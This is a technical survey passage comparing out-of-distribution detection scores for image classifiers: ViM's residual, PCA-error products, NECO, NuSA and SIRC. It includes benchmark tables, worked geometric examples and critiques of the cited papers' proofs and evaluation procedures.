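Every choice of D is a guess about the directions in which outliers differ from the training data. Setting D = C works best if the main directions describe differences between classes and outliers deviate in the remaining directions. The 95% rule relies on outliers deviating in the directions where the training features vary least, regardless of the number of classes. ActSub's rule relies on outliers deviating in directions that have little effect on the logits, even if the training features vary a lot in them.

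Outliers can also deviate in the directions that ViM keeps. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) proposes this as the reason feature-based detectors sometimes miss image artefacts with very unfamiliar colours. Colour differences may lie along directions in which the training features vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives such directions less weight, and ViM's residual gives them none.

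Zöngür and colleagues provide clearer evidence using the direction p, along which all the logits rise equally. They scored each image by comparing the direction of one part of its feature with the directions of the same part of training features, and tried several ways of choosing that part. They also combined this score with a log-sum-exp score computed from the other part. The table gives AUROCs in percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

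| Part used for the feature score | Far-OOD, feature score alone | Far-OOD, combined | Near-OOD, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA residual, D = 512 | 71.55 | 96.17 | 80.40 |
| PCA residual with p added | 90.62 | 96.73 | 80.69 |
| Null space of the weights | 92.20 | 96.78 | 80.04 |
| ActSub's equal-length split | 92.74 | 96.96 | 84.24 |

Moving the single direction p into the residual raised the feature score's far-OOD AUROC by 19 points. PCA had put p largely among the main directions because the training features vary a lot along it, but p also contained much of the evidence about outliers. The gain is for a score that compares directions, so it doesn't show how much the same change would improve ViM's residual length as an outlier score.

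ViM would probably gain much less from the same change, because its log-sum-exp term already measures movement along p. Adding cp to a feature raises every logit by c, which raises the log-sum-exp by c as well. The combined scores in the table are consistent with this, since adding p to the residual improved their far-OOD AUROC by only 0.6 points.

Low-variance directions can contain more noise than evidence. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the PCA residual, which ViM relies on, from the features of convolutional networks before computing other scores. This improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which magnifies noise in the directions with the least variance. ViM doesn't divide by the variance, so the same noise should harm its residual less.

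## Multiplying instead of adding

ViM needs the constant α because it adds a length to a logit. Dividing the residual's length by the length of the whole feature gives a unitless ratio that can multiply a logit score directly. Guan, Liu and colleagues use this ratio, while NECO uses the corresponding ratio for the part of the feature inside the subspace. Both products are high for familiar inputs, whereas ViM's score is low for them.

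The ratio is older than ViM. NuSA, the null-space score of Cook and colleagues, compares the part of a feature in the span of the weights with the whole feature. It flags inputs for which this ratio is low and uses no logits. They trained small networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treated the other five as outliers, repeating this for all 252 possible splits. On average, NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors but lost to three others, including one based on nearest neighbours. Puzzlingly, they add the ratio to a loss that training minimises, which should push the training features towards the low ratios that the detector rejects.

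### Why the plain PCA error was weak

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted centred PCA to the features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They kept 256 of the 2,048 directions and measured each residual from the training mean μ. They expected outliers to have longer residuals, but the lengths for ID images and outliers largely overlapped. To find out why, they split the length into two factors:

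‖residual‖ = ‖x − μ‖ sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the centred feature and its projection onto the subspace. Outliers tended to have larger angles, but their features also lay closer to the mean. If an ID feature is 20 units from the mean with sin θ = 0.5, and an outlier is 16 units away with sin θ = 0.625, both residuals have a length of 10.

Guan and colleagues estimated the average squared distance from the mean as 393 for ID images. For the outliers, they calculated upper bounds of 388 on Textures, 370 on iNaturalist, 335 on SUN and 334 on Places. These bounds include a correction for skewed feature values, which is unnecessary because a sample average is an unbiased estimate of the expected squared distance whatever the shape of the distribution. Leaving out the correction would lower the outlier figures and strengthen the conclusion. They leave open why outliers have less variable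 features.

The overlap also depends on the origin and the number of directions. ViM uses a different origin and, by default, keeps 1,000 directions for a network of this size. In the same experiments, ViM reached an AUROC of 96.74% on Textures, compared with 85.99% for log-sum-exp alone, so ViM's residual must have separated those images well.

### The regularised error and the product

Guan and colleagues' remedy is to divide the error by the length of the feature:

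r(x) = ‖residual from μ‖ / ‖x‖

Earlier work found that ID features are usually longer than outlier features, so dividing by length shrinks the error more for ID images. The numerator is measured from the training mean and the denominator from the origin, so r is not exactly sin θ. Dividing by ‖x − μ‖ would give sin θ, but Guan and colleagues don't compare the two denominators.

r can also exceed one because the residual is measured from the mean and the length from the origin. For example, if the mean is (0, 4) and the main direction is horizontal, the input (0, 1) has a residual of 3 and a length of 1, so r = 3.

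The regularised error was higher for outliers on average, but it still separated them only weakly. Guan and colleagues therefore multiply it into a logit score:

(1 − r) × ln Σ exp(lᵢ)

An input with a log-sum-exp of 10 scores 7 if r is 0.3 and 5 if r is 0.5. The method combines the two scores by multiplication rather than addition to give the error more influence and to avoid needing a coefficient to weight one score against the other.

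The same factor can multiply other confidence scores. The table shows results on ResNet-50, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. ReAct caps large feature values before computing log-sum-exp.

| Logit score | AUROC alone | AUROC times (1 − r) | FPR95 alone | FPR95 times (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.99 | 84.60 | 66.95 | 62.71 |
| Log-sum-exp | 86.17 | 88.81 | 58.41 | 49.50 |
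| ReAct | 92.95 | 95.78 | 31.43 | 18.66 |

The factor raised AUROC by 2.6 to 2.8 points in each row. More than half of the gain for log-sum-exp came from Textures, where AUROC rose by 6.6 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 points on the other three sets. One would expect a residual to help more on Textures, since a texture differs from an object in ways that have little to do with class.

Most of the clipped product's improvement over plain log-sum-exp comes from clipping. ReAct alone added 6.8 points, and the factor added the remaining 2.8 to reach 95.78%. ViM averaged 85.83% in the same comparison, 3 points behind the unclipped product and 10 points behind the clipped one. The 3-point difference is the fairer comparison, because Guan and colleagues didn't give ViM clipped features. ViM remained better on Textures, at 96.74% against 92.59% for the unclipped product and 95.95% for the clipped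 one.

On the smaller CIFAR datasets, the unclipped product and ViM did about equally well. Each dataset was tested with seven outlier sets and two networks, a ResNet-34 and a WideResNet. The product had the higher average AUROC on both ResNet-34s, while ViM had the higher average on both WideResNets. Multiplying log-sum-exp by the factor raised its average AUROC in all four cases, but on the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 it also raised the FPR95 slightly, from 24.71% to 25.19%.

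The factor lowers the AUROC on some datasets, which the averages don't show. In Guan and colleagues' detailed results for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the factor to ReAct raised the AUROC on house numbers from 92.22% to 95.08% but lowered it on Places from 79.73% to 76.73%.

Guan and colleagues found that the number of directions mattered little over a wide range, and that the method still worked when the subspace kept only 70% of the original signal. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) kept the product but computed the error after a nonlinear transformation of the features. This raised the average AUROC with log-sum-exp from 88.81% to 92.61%.

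### NECO and neural collapse

NECO, short for "neural collapse-based out-of-distribution detection", measures the part of the feature that ViM discards. In neural collapse, each class's features gather at their mean, and the class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Ben Ammar and colleagues propose that the mean feature of the outliers also becomes perpendicular to every class mean as training continues.

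They tested this by training a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images and house numbers as outliers. At intervals during training, they computed the cosine between the outliers' mean and each class mean, and averaged the absolute values. The average fell towards zero.

If outliers are perpendicular to the class means, little of their length should lie in the subspace that those means span. NECO finds this subspace by PCA on the training features and computes

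‖Px‖ / ‖x‖

where Px is the projection of x onto the subspace. The ratio should be close to one for ID inputs and close to zero for outliers.

For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the ratio by the largest logit. They argue that a transformer's final representation is harder to interpret as features, so the ratio needs calibrating, and that the logit adds class information. They also point out that the full geometry of collapse can't form when there are more classes than feature dimensions. For example, a thousand class means at equal angles need 999 dimensions, but ViT-B/16 has 768.

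With many classes, the measured cosines are weak evidence that the ratio is small. In a 768-dimensional space, a vector can have a cosine of only 0.036 with each of 768 perpendicular directions and still lie entirely within their span. Its ratio would then be one even though its average cosine is close to zero.

### What the theorem proves

Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that, in a network with all these properties, the number of directions can be chosen so that the ratio is zero for the outliers' mean but not for any non-zero ID feature.

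The first part is only about the outliers' mean. Suppose the subspace is the horizontal axis and there are two outliers, (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Their mean is (0, 1), which has a ratio of zero, but each outlier has a ratio of 0.95 and would look familiar. Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and, to fill it, also hypothesize that the outliers form their own cluster at equal angles to the ID classes. In their plots of the first two principal components, the outliers lie near the origin, but the ratio also depends on all the other directions in the subspace.

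The proof contains an error, though its conclusion about the mean still holds. One step assumes that two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular when projected onto a smaller subspace. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both project to (1, 0) on the horizontal axis. A direct argument avoids this step. If the class means span the principal subspace, a vector perpendicular to all of them is perpendicular to the subspace, so its projection is zero.

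Evidence on the premise is mixed. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) reports that training at a high softmax temperature brought outliers closer to perpendicular and improved detection with NECO. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) also links stronger collapse to better detection, but with the energy score rather than NECO.

Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that ViT does well because it is more collapsed than the other networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found the opposite relation between transformers and convolutional networks. They measured misalignment between class means and weights, where zero is perfect alignment. Their fine-tuned vision transformers had values between 0.85 and 1.27, while VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, had values between 0.03 and 0.13. NECO was among the more frequent winners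 on VGG-13, while ViM and the residual were among the leading scores on the transformers. These results fit the idea that NECO benefits from collapse, but not the claim that collapse is strongest in transformers.

### NECO's results on ImageNet

The next table gives average AUROCs, in percent, over ImageNet-O, Textures, iNaturalist, SUN and Places. SwinV2 is a later version of Swin.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | SwinV2 | DeiT |
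|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 92.99 | 76.75 | 75.86 |
| NECO's ratio alone | 91.51 | 78.31 | 60.10 |
| NECO (ratio × largest logit) | 94.05 | 80.56 | 77.44 |
| Log-sum-exp | 93.45 | 73.59 | 71.51 |
| Residual | 90.85 | 73.47 | 77.18 |
| ViM | 93.56 | 77.29 | 79.13 |

NECO beat both of its factors on all three networks, so the ratio and the largest logit contain different information. It had the highest average of all the scores tested on ViT-B/16, and the third highest on SwinV2, behind ReAct and the Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95 was about 2 points lower than ViM's on ViT-B/16 and 11 points lower on SwinV2.

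The small lead of 0.49 points on ViT-B/16 may come from tuning. Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the number of directions separately for each outlier set, minimising FPR95 on the test outliers themselves. On ViT-B/16, they kept 140 directions for ImageNet-O and 490 for iNaturalist, but gave ViM its recommended 512 throughout. When the outliers are unknown, they suggest keeping 90% of the variance. They report that performance is fairly stable above a certain dimension, but a lead this small could still disappear with a fixed choice.

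On the near-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, ViM scored slightly higher than NECO on the same network (90.71% against 90.45%). NECO scored higher on the far-OOD sets (96.58% against 96.12%).

On SwinV2, NECO's lead over ViM is larger, at 3.3 points, but NECO uses the largest logit and ViM uses log-sum-exp. The largest logit alone was 3.2 points better than log-sum-exp on this network, so much of the lead could come from the logit score rather than from multiplying. The same problem is worse on a ResNet-50, where NECO beat ViM by more than 4 points. Log-sum-exp had an average AUROC of 49.48% there, no better than guessing, although Guan and colleagues measured 86.17% on their ResNet-50. A fair test of multiplying against adding would use the same residual and the same logit score for both.

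NECO's clearest weakness is on DeiT, where its average AUROC was 77.44%, against 79.13% for ViM, and even the maximum softmax probability reached 79.05%. However, NECO's FPR95 was much lower than ViM's, at 63.90% against 81.83%. Without the logit factor, NECO's ratio had an AUROC of only 60.10%, while ViM's residual, which is not divided by feature length, had 77.18%. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that DeiT's training, in which the network also learns from another network's outputs, may hinder collapse. Another possibility is that the lengths of DeiT's features help identify outliers, and dividing by length removes this evidence.

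### Two ratios, one angle

If both methods used the same subspace and measured every length from the same origin, their ratios would carry the same geometric information. By Pythagoras,

‖Px‖² + ‖residual‖² = ‖x‖²

Dividing by ‖x‖² gives

(‖Px‖ / ‖x‖)² + (‖residual‖ / ‖x‖)² = 1

The first ratio is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the subspace, and the second is the sine. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the point (3, 4) had a length of 5, a residual of 1.4 and a projection of length 4.8. Its ratios are 0.96 and 0.28, and 0.96² + 0.28² = 1. When one ratio rises, the other falls, so either one alone ranks inputs in the same order and gives the same AUROC.

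After multiplication by a logit score, the two ratios are no longer interchangeable. NECO multiplies by cos θ, while the other method, with a single origin, would multiply by 1 − sin θ. These react differently to the same angle:

| Share of squared length outside the subspace | cos θ | 1 − sin θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.684 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.293 |

If a typical ID feature has 10% of its squared length outside the subspace and an outlier has 50%, NECO's factor is about 25% lower for the outlier, and the other factor is more than 50% lower. The logits therefore have more influence in NECO for the same geometry. To match an ID image's NECO score, an outlier would need a largest logit 34% higher than the ID image's, but to match the ID image's score under the other product, it would need a logit score 133% higher.

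The identity fails when the origins differ. Guan and colleagues use two different origins in their ratio, and NECO can too. NECO's formula measures both lengths from zero, but its pseudocode passes the feature to a fitted PCA model, and a standard PCA function subtracts the training mean before projecting.

NuSA's ratio is also a cosine, but of the angle between the feature vector and the span of the weights. Ben Ammar and colleagues omit the necessary squares on the lengths under the square root when they print its formula, which would make the ratio depend on the scale of the features. They also report an average AUROC of 90.92% for NuSA on ViT-B/16, which is hard to explain because that network's weights normally span the whole feature space, so the original ratio would be one for every image. They presumably used a smaller subspace.

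### How a product differs from a sum

The earlier three-dimensional example shows how the methods differ. The logits are the first two coordinates, the residual is the third, and all lengths are measured from the origin. In this table, a high score means the input looks familiar, so ViM's sum form has its sign reversed.

| Feature | ViM, sign reversed | cos θ × largest logit | (1 − sin θ) × log-sum-exp |
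|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0.5), a training feature | 0.02 | 3.97 | 3.52 |
| (4, 0, 1.5) | −7.98 | 3.75 | 2.61 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | −2.31 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| (1, 1, 0.1) | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| (40, 0, 5) | 0.00 | 39.69 | 35.04 |

ViM accepts the input (1, 1, 0.1) because its short residual offsets its weak logits. The products score it far below the training feature because neither geometric factor can exceed one, so a short residual can at most leave the confidence unchanged.

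The products are less sensitive than ViM to the second input. This input's residual is three times as long as a training feature's, but NECO's score falls by only 6%. NECO may fail to detect the input if the largest logits of ID images vary by more than 6%.

The last input is the training feature multiplied by ten. ViM's two terms cancel, while the products give the longer feature a much more familiar score. If a feature shrank towards zero, its NECO score would too, whereas ViM classifies the zero feature as in-distribution. Products therefore work better on outliers with short features and worse on those with long ones.

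A product has no α to estimate, and it doesn't change if someone multiplies the features by 10 and divides the weights by 10. It still fixes a balance between its two factors. For positive scores, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(product) = ln(geometric factor) + ln(logit score)

Each factor in the product has an exponent of one, so the factor that varies more in relative terms has more influence on the ranking. Changing the geometric factor's exponent would change its influence, so a product also has an adjustable constant, which is one by default.

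The zero point of the logits also matters. Adding the same constant to every bias shifts log-sum-exp but leaves every probability unchanged, as *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out. Suppose input A has a geometric factor of 0.9 and a log-sum-exp of 10, while input B has 0.6 and 14. The table shows their products after the same constant is added to every bias.

| Change to every bias | A | B | More familiar |
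|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | 18.0 | 14.4 | A |
| None | 9.0 | 8.4 | A |
| Subtract 8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | B |
| Subtract 20 | −9.0 | −3.6 | B |

Adding a large constant to every logit makes the geometric factor dominate the score. Subtracting a large enough constant makes log-sum-exp negative, which reverses the residual's intended effect. For example, if two inputs both have a log-sum-exp of −5 and their factors are 0.9 and 0.6, they score −4.5 and −3.0, so the second input looks more familiar despite its longer residual. ViM also depends on the biases, through α and its origin, but once these are fixed, a longer residual has the same effect on every input.

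Ordinary softmax training makes this reversal unlikely. Weight decay pushes each input's logits towards a sum of zero. When they do sum to zero, the largest can't be negative, and log-sum-exp is at least ln C for C classes, or about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. Classifiers trained with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class lack this protection, since an input that matches no class should have a negative logit for every class. NECO is more prone to the reversal than scores that use log-sum-exp, because the largest logit becomes negative before log-sum-exp does.

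Passing log-probabilities instead of logits would break both products, as it breaks ViM. The residual would have the opposite effect in NECO, and the product with log-sum-exp would be zero for every input.

Subtracting each input's mean logit first would make both products independent of a shared bias and keep the logit score from going negative. But it would also remove any movement along p, the direction that raises all logits together. Zöngür and colleagues found that this movement contains much of the evidence about outliers on ResNet-50. Multiplying by the maximum softmax probability also avoids negative scores but discards the same evidence. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the product with maximum softmax probability had an AUROC 4.2 points lower than the product with log-sum-exp.

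## Letting the residual count only when it is abnormal

In both a sum and a product, the residual changes every input's score, even when the residual's length is ordinary. Small variations within the ordinary range are weak evidence that an image is OOD, but they can still move a correct prediction below a wrong one in the ranking. This matters when the detector also has to catch the classifier's mistakes. Xia and Bouganis designed a hybrid for that purpose, SIRC ("softmax information retaining combination"), which mostly ignores the residual until it is unusually long.

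### Rejecting mistakes as well as outliers

A selective classifier can decline to answer. When some inputs are outliers, it should accept the ID images it classifies correctly and reject outliers and the ID images it misclassifies. Xia and Bouganis call this task selective classification in the presence of OOD data. They measure the average penalty over the accepted inputs, and the user decides how heavily to penalize a misclassified ID image relative to an outlier.

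OOD detection treats misclassified ID images as inputs to accept. A method can therefore improve at OOD detection by giving misclassified images lower outlier scores. Suppose eight correctly classified images get outlier scores of 1 to 8, two misclassified images get 10 and 12, and four outliers get 9, 11, 13 and 14. The AUROC for OOD detection is 92.5%, and a threshold of 8.5 accepts only the eight correctly classified images. If another method gives the two misclassified images 3.5 and 5.5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the AUROC rises to 100%, but any threshold that accepts all eight correctly classified images also accepts the two misclassified ones.

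Xia and Bouganis found this pattern on a ResNet-50 with the iNaturalist plants as outliers. Log-sum-exp separated the plants from all ID images better than the maximum softmax probability did. When only correctly classified ID images were included, the two scores were almost equal, with AUROCs of 94.13% and 94.23%. Log-sum-exp was much worse at identifying mistakes, with an AUROC of 82.05% against 90.41%. The softmax does better there because training fits it to the probability of each class, so one minus the largest probability estimates the chance of an error.

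### The SIRC formula

SIRC combines a softmax score S₁ with a feature score S₂. Both must be high for familiar inputs, so S₂ is the negative of the residual length.

SIRC = −(S₁max − S₁)(1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a]))

S₁max is the highest value S₁ can take, which is 1 for the maximum softmax probability. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on ID data, and b to one divided by that standard deviation, so choosing them requires no outliers.

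With these settings the formula becomes much simpler. Let p be the maximum softmax probability, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which the residual is longer than the ID average. Then −b[S₂ − a] equals z − 3, and reversing the sign gives the outlier score

(1 − p)(1 + exp(z − 3))

The residual multiplies the softmax's estimate of the chance of an error. The table shows the result for a prediction with p = 0.99.

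| Residual length | Multiplier | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 1.007 | 0.0101 |
| Average | 1.05 | 0.0105 |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| 6 standard deviations above average | 21.1 | 0.211 |

An image with p = 0.8 and an average residual scores 0.210. A 99% confident prediction with a residual six standard deviations longer than average is therefore about as suspect as an 80% confident prediction with an average residual.

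Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln(1 − p) + ln(1 + exp(z − 3)). Increasing the residual's length from average to one standard deviation above adds only 0.08 to this sum, while increasing it from six to seven standard deviations above average adds 0.97. SIRC therefore ranks inputs almost entirely by softmax when their residuals are of ordinary length, and adds the residual's length at nearly full weight when the residual is very long.

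*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best possible rule for this task and calls SIRC effective but heuristic. The rule rejects an input when a weighted sum of two quantities exceeds a threshold. The first is the chance of an error, 1 − p, where p is the true probability of the most likely class. The second is a density ratio, which measures how much more likely the input is under the outlier distribution than under the ID distribution. The weights depend on the penalties for mistakes and on how many rejections the user can tolerate.

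Multiplying out SIRC gives a similar sum:

(1 − p) + (1 − p) exp(z − 3)

The exponential is a plausible approximation to the density ratio. If residual lengths followed normal distributions of equal width, with the outliers' mean one standard deviation higher, the ratio would be proportional to exp(z). But SIRC also multiplies this term by 1 − p, so when p is 1 the outlier score is zero regardless of the residual's length, whereas the best rule could still reject the input. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 when the other classes' probabilities total less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A program can avoid this rounding error by adding up those probabilities instead of subtracting p from 1.

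### Three decision boundaries

If we plot inputs with S₁ on the horizontal axis and S₂ on the vertical axis, the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs is a straight line for a threshold on a sum and a hyperbola for a threshold on a product. SIRC's boundary is an S-shaped curve that is nearly vertical where residuals are ordinary and bends towards higher confidence as they get longer.

The next table gives the smallest maximum softmax probability, p, that each method accepts. The thresholds are set so that all three methods require p to be at least 0.52 when the residual is average. The weight in the sum is set so that the sum and SIRC require the same p when the residual is six standard deviations above average. The product multiplies p by a geometric factor that averages 0.7 and falls by 0.05 for each standard deviation the residual rises.

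| Residual, in standard deviations from average | Sum | Product | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 8 | rejects all | rejects all | 0.997 |

Most ID images have residuals within two standard deviations of the average. Over that range, the probability needed for acceptance rises by 0.30 with the sum, compared with 0.13 with SIRC. The sum therefore accepts some doubtful predictions because their residuals are short, and rejects others with higher confidence because their residuals are slightly long. A smaller weight on the residual would reduce this problem but make the sum less sensitive to very long residuals.

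In a product, a given change in the geometric factor has the largest effect on the most confident inputs. Xia and Bouganis object that this blurs the difference between correct and wrong predictions at high confidence. SIRC also avoids the zero-point problem of products, because adding a constant to S₂ shifts a by the same amount. The last row shows SIRC's weakness, which is that it still accepts a sufficiently confident input even when the residual is extremely long.

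### Results on ImageNet-200

Xia and Bouganis trained three kinds of convolutional network on ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 ImageNet classes, and averaged the results over five training runs of each. Their 2024 paper, *Augmenting the Softmax with Additional Confidence Scores for Improved Selective Classification*, extended the test to ten outlier sets. The version of SIRC in the next table uses the residual and replaces 1 − p in the formula with the softmax entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when the network is certain. Both measures compare the inputs to be rejected only with correctly classified ID images.

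| Network | Mistakes, AUROC: entropy | SIRC | ViM | Outliers, FPR95: entropy | SIRC | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.07 | 90.13 | 80.62 | 36.06 | 28.42 | 35.65 |
| MobileNetV2 | 89.01 | 89.11 | 80.20 | 34.62 | 32.95 | 51.43 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.04 | 89.92 | 76.63 | 32.66 | 26.51 | 42.06 |

SIRC identified mistakes about as well as entropy and accepted 1.7 to 7.6 percentage points fewer outliers. The gain was smallest on MobileNetV2, where the residual alone had an average AUROC of only 40.43%. SIRC also didn't help with outliers from classes very close to the training classes, such as crickets when grasshoppers are a training class.

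The best score also depends on how common outliers are and how heavily mistakes on them are penalized. When mistakes on ID images account for most of the total penalty, the plain maximum softmax probability works best. SIRC surpasses it as outliers become more important. On ResNet-50, ViM beat the maximum softmax probability only for outliers very unlike the training images, and was always worse for similar ones.

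### The colonoscopy frames

The following FPR95 figures for ResNet-50 show what each method gained or lost by adding the residual to its logit or softmax score.

| Outliers | Log-sum-exp | ViM | Entropy | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy frames | 14.19 | 44.55 | 17.55 | 18.10 |
| iNaturalist | 31.70 | 56.97 | 28.01 | 28.51 |
| Textures | 22.50 | 7.62 | 30.79 | 15.70 |
| Random noise | 29.05 | 0.31 | 51.63 | 4.89 |
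| Colorectal tissue slides | 5.00 | 8.84 | 23.43 | 20.42 |

On the colonoscopy frames, where the residual did worse than guessing, adding it lowered ViM's result by 30 points and SIRC's by about half a point. In ViM, the frames' short residuals offset their weak logits. In SIRC, a residual of average length or less hardly changes the score, because it gives a multiplier between 1 and 1.05.

The frames come from only 30 videos, so many of them are probably near-duplicates. But the residual also failed on iNaturalist's plant images, with an AUROC of 40.07%. Wang and colleagues had measured 76.76% on the same images with BiT. Xia and Bouganis also found that the residual worked much better on BiT than on their own networks, and suggest that BiT's different normalisation layers may be responsible. Their use of ViM's default of 1,000 directions for ResNet-50 may also have affected the residual,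 since setting the dimension to the number of classes would have given 200.

### In ViM's defence

ViM detects mistakes poorly, but Wang and colleagues built it for a different task, separating outliers from all ID images. The colonoscopy frames and the plants are outliers, so its poor results on them are failures at that task.

Another argument for ViM is that SIRC can underuse a strong residual. ViM accepted fewer outliers than SIRC on five of the ten sets, including Textures and noise. However, the two methods start from different logit scores. On Textures, adding the residual lowered FPR95 by about 15 points for both methods. On the colorectal slides, log-sum-exp alone was better than either hybrid, so the residual doesn't explain ViM's lead over SIRC there.

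The nearest-neighbour score gives clearer evidence that SIRC can waste the information in a good score. On noise images, its FPR95 was 1.18% alone but 17.47% when SIRC combined it with entropy. A confident outlier has low entropy, and the multiplier may be too small to make up for that.

Xia and Bouganis also proposed SIRC+, which uses several feature scores, with one multiplier for each. A single abnormal score can then raise the outlier score even if the others are normal. On ResNet-50, combining the residual, the nearest-neighbour distance and the sum of absolute feature values lowered the average FPR95 from 28.42% to 24.74%. On the colonoscopy frames, the FPR95 was 15.12%, better than with entropy alone. The AUROC for detecting mistakes was only 0.1 points lower than with entropy alone.

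### Tests from 2026

In *GPify*, Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2026) repeated the comparison on four networks, two of them transformers. They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used 50 others as outliers. Each cell gives two AUROCs, the first for separating mistakes from correctly classified images and the second for separating outliers from them. SIRC combines the residual with the maximum softmax probability.

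| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Residual | SIRC | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 89.73 / 86.53 | 81.76 / 82.37 | 90.00 / 87.12 | 85.89 / 85.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 87.58 / 83.82 | 45.65 / 41.92 | 87.70 / 83.82 | 67.34 / 68.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.27 / 80.76 | 86.03 / 85.38 | 83.87 / 81.52 | 86.58 / 85.65 |
| Swin-B | 90.90 / 86.96 | 86.95 / 86.78 | 91.26 / 87.73 | 88.26 / 87.76 |

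On EfficientNet-B0, as in the colonoscopy result, the residual hurt ViM but left SIRC almost unchanged. SIRC relies on the assumption that the feature score can't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. On ViT-B/16, however, the residual did so better than the softmax, and SIRC suppressed most of that evidence. The test used only 1,000 ID images, so differences of a fraction of a point mean little.

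GPify, the score proposed by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, multiplies the amount by which softmax confidence exceeds chance by a percentile from a model of how common each feature vector is among ID images. For an ID image at the median, this halves the confidence above chance, so even ordinary variation affects the score. They also put the same model into SIRC to compare the two ways of combining fairly. With percentiles computed from the ID images used to fit the model, GPify was 3.0 to 3.5 points worse than SIRC at identifying mistakes on three networks, but 2.7 points better on ViT-B/16. When they instead computed the percentiles from samples drawn from the model, and tuned the spread of those samples to identify mistakes, GPify stayed within 0.8 points of SIRC on those three networks.

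Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* for keeping the two scores separate. Their system accepts an input only if it passes one threshold for OOD detection and another for confidence in the prediction. In the plane of the two scores, the boundary is a right-angled corner, so high confidence can't make up for failing the OOD test. Rejecting an input that fails either test is a literal version of the logical "or" that Yang and colleagues attribute to sums.

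The tests used mixtures of ID images and outliers, and the metric was the area under the risk–coverage curve. This is the average error rate among accepted inputs as the system accepts more ID images, with each accepted outlier counted as an error. Lower is better, and the table gives the area multiplied by 1,000. The networks are a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT trained on ImageNet-1K.

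| Method | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| ViM | 270.5 | 359.4 | 299.9 | 139.8 |
| SIRC with the residual | 198.9 | 354.7 | 245.2 | 102.9 |
| Softmax and SIRC, two thresholds | 197.2 | 353.1 | 241.0 | 98.1 |
| Softmax and ViM, two thresholds | 198.4 | 321.1 | 231.7 | 81.9 |

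With one threshold, SIRC beat the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-100 but was slightly worse on ImageNet. A version of the rule from Narasimhan and colleagues that also used the residual had a better theoretical basis than SIRC but performed almost the same on both datasets.

With two thresholds, ViM was more useful than SIRC in three of the four columns. The softmax threshold already catches many of the mistakes that ViM misses, so ViM only has to find outliers. However, Li, Sha and colleagues picked the best pair of thresholds on the test data at every level of coverage. Two thresholds can't do worse than one under that procedure, so the only fair comparison is between the last two rows.

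They also ran a more realistic test, with ReAct in place of ViM. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the outliers and tested them on handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted inputs that are correct against the share of ID images correctly accepted. It was 26.0 with two thresholds, 24.9 with ReAct alone and 24.4 with the softmax alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have reached 31.9.

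## Replacing the residual's length with a distance or a direction

SIRC differs from ViM in when the residual affects the score, but both measure the residual only by its length. For BiT, this reduces 1,048 coordinates to a single number. Examples with two coordinates show what information this can lose.

Suppose the residual's first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 over the training images and its second has one of 0.2. The residuals (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally long, but the first is an ordinary one standard deviation from the average, while the second is ten.

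Suppose that the residuals of dogs cluster around (2, 0) and those of cats around (0, 2). An outlier's residual of (−2, 0) has an ordinary length but points in a different direction from those of both classes. The network classifies another outlier as a dog, but its residual is (0, 2), which is normal for a cat and not for a dog.

Later scores try to recover this information by weighting each direction by its variance, by comparing directions, or by using the predicted class.

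### Weighting each direction by its variance

The squared length of a residual is the sum of its squared coordinates, Σ rᵢ². The Mahalanobis distance divides each square by that coordinate's variance λᵢ on ID data:

Σ rᵢ² / λᵢ

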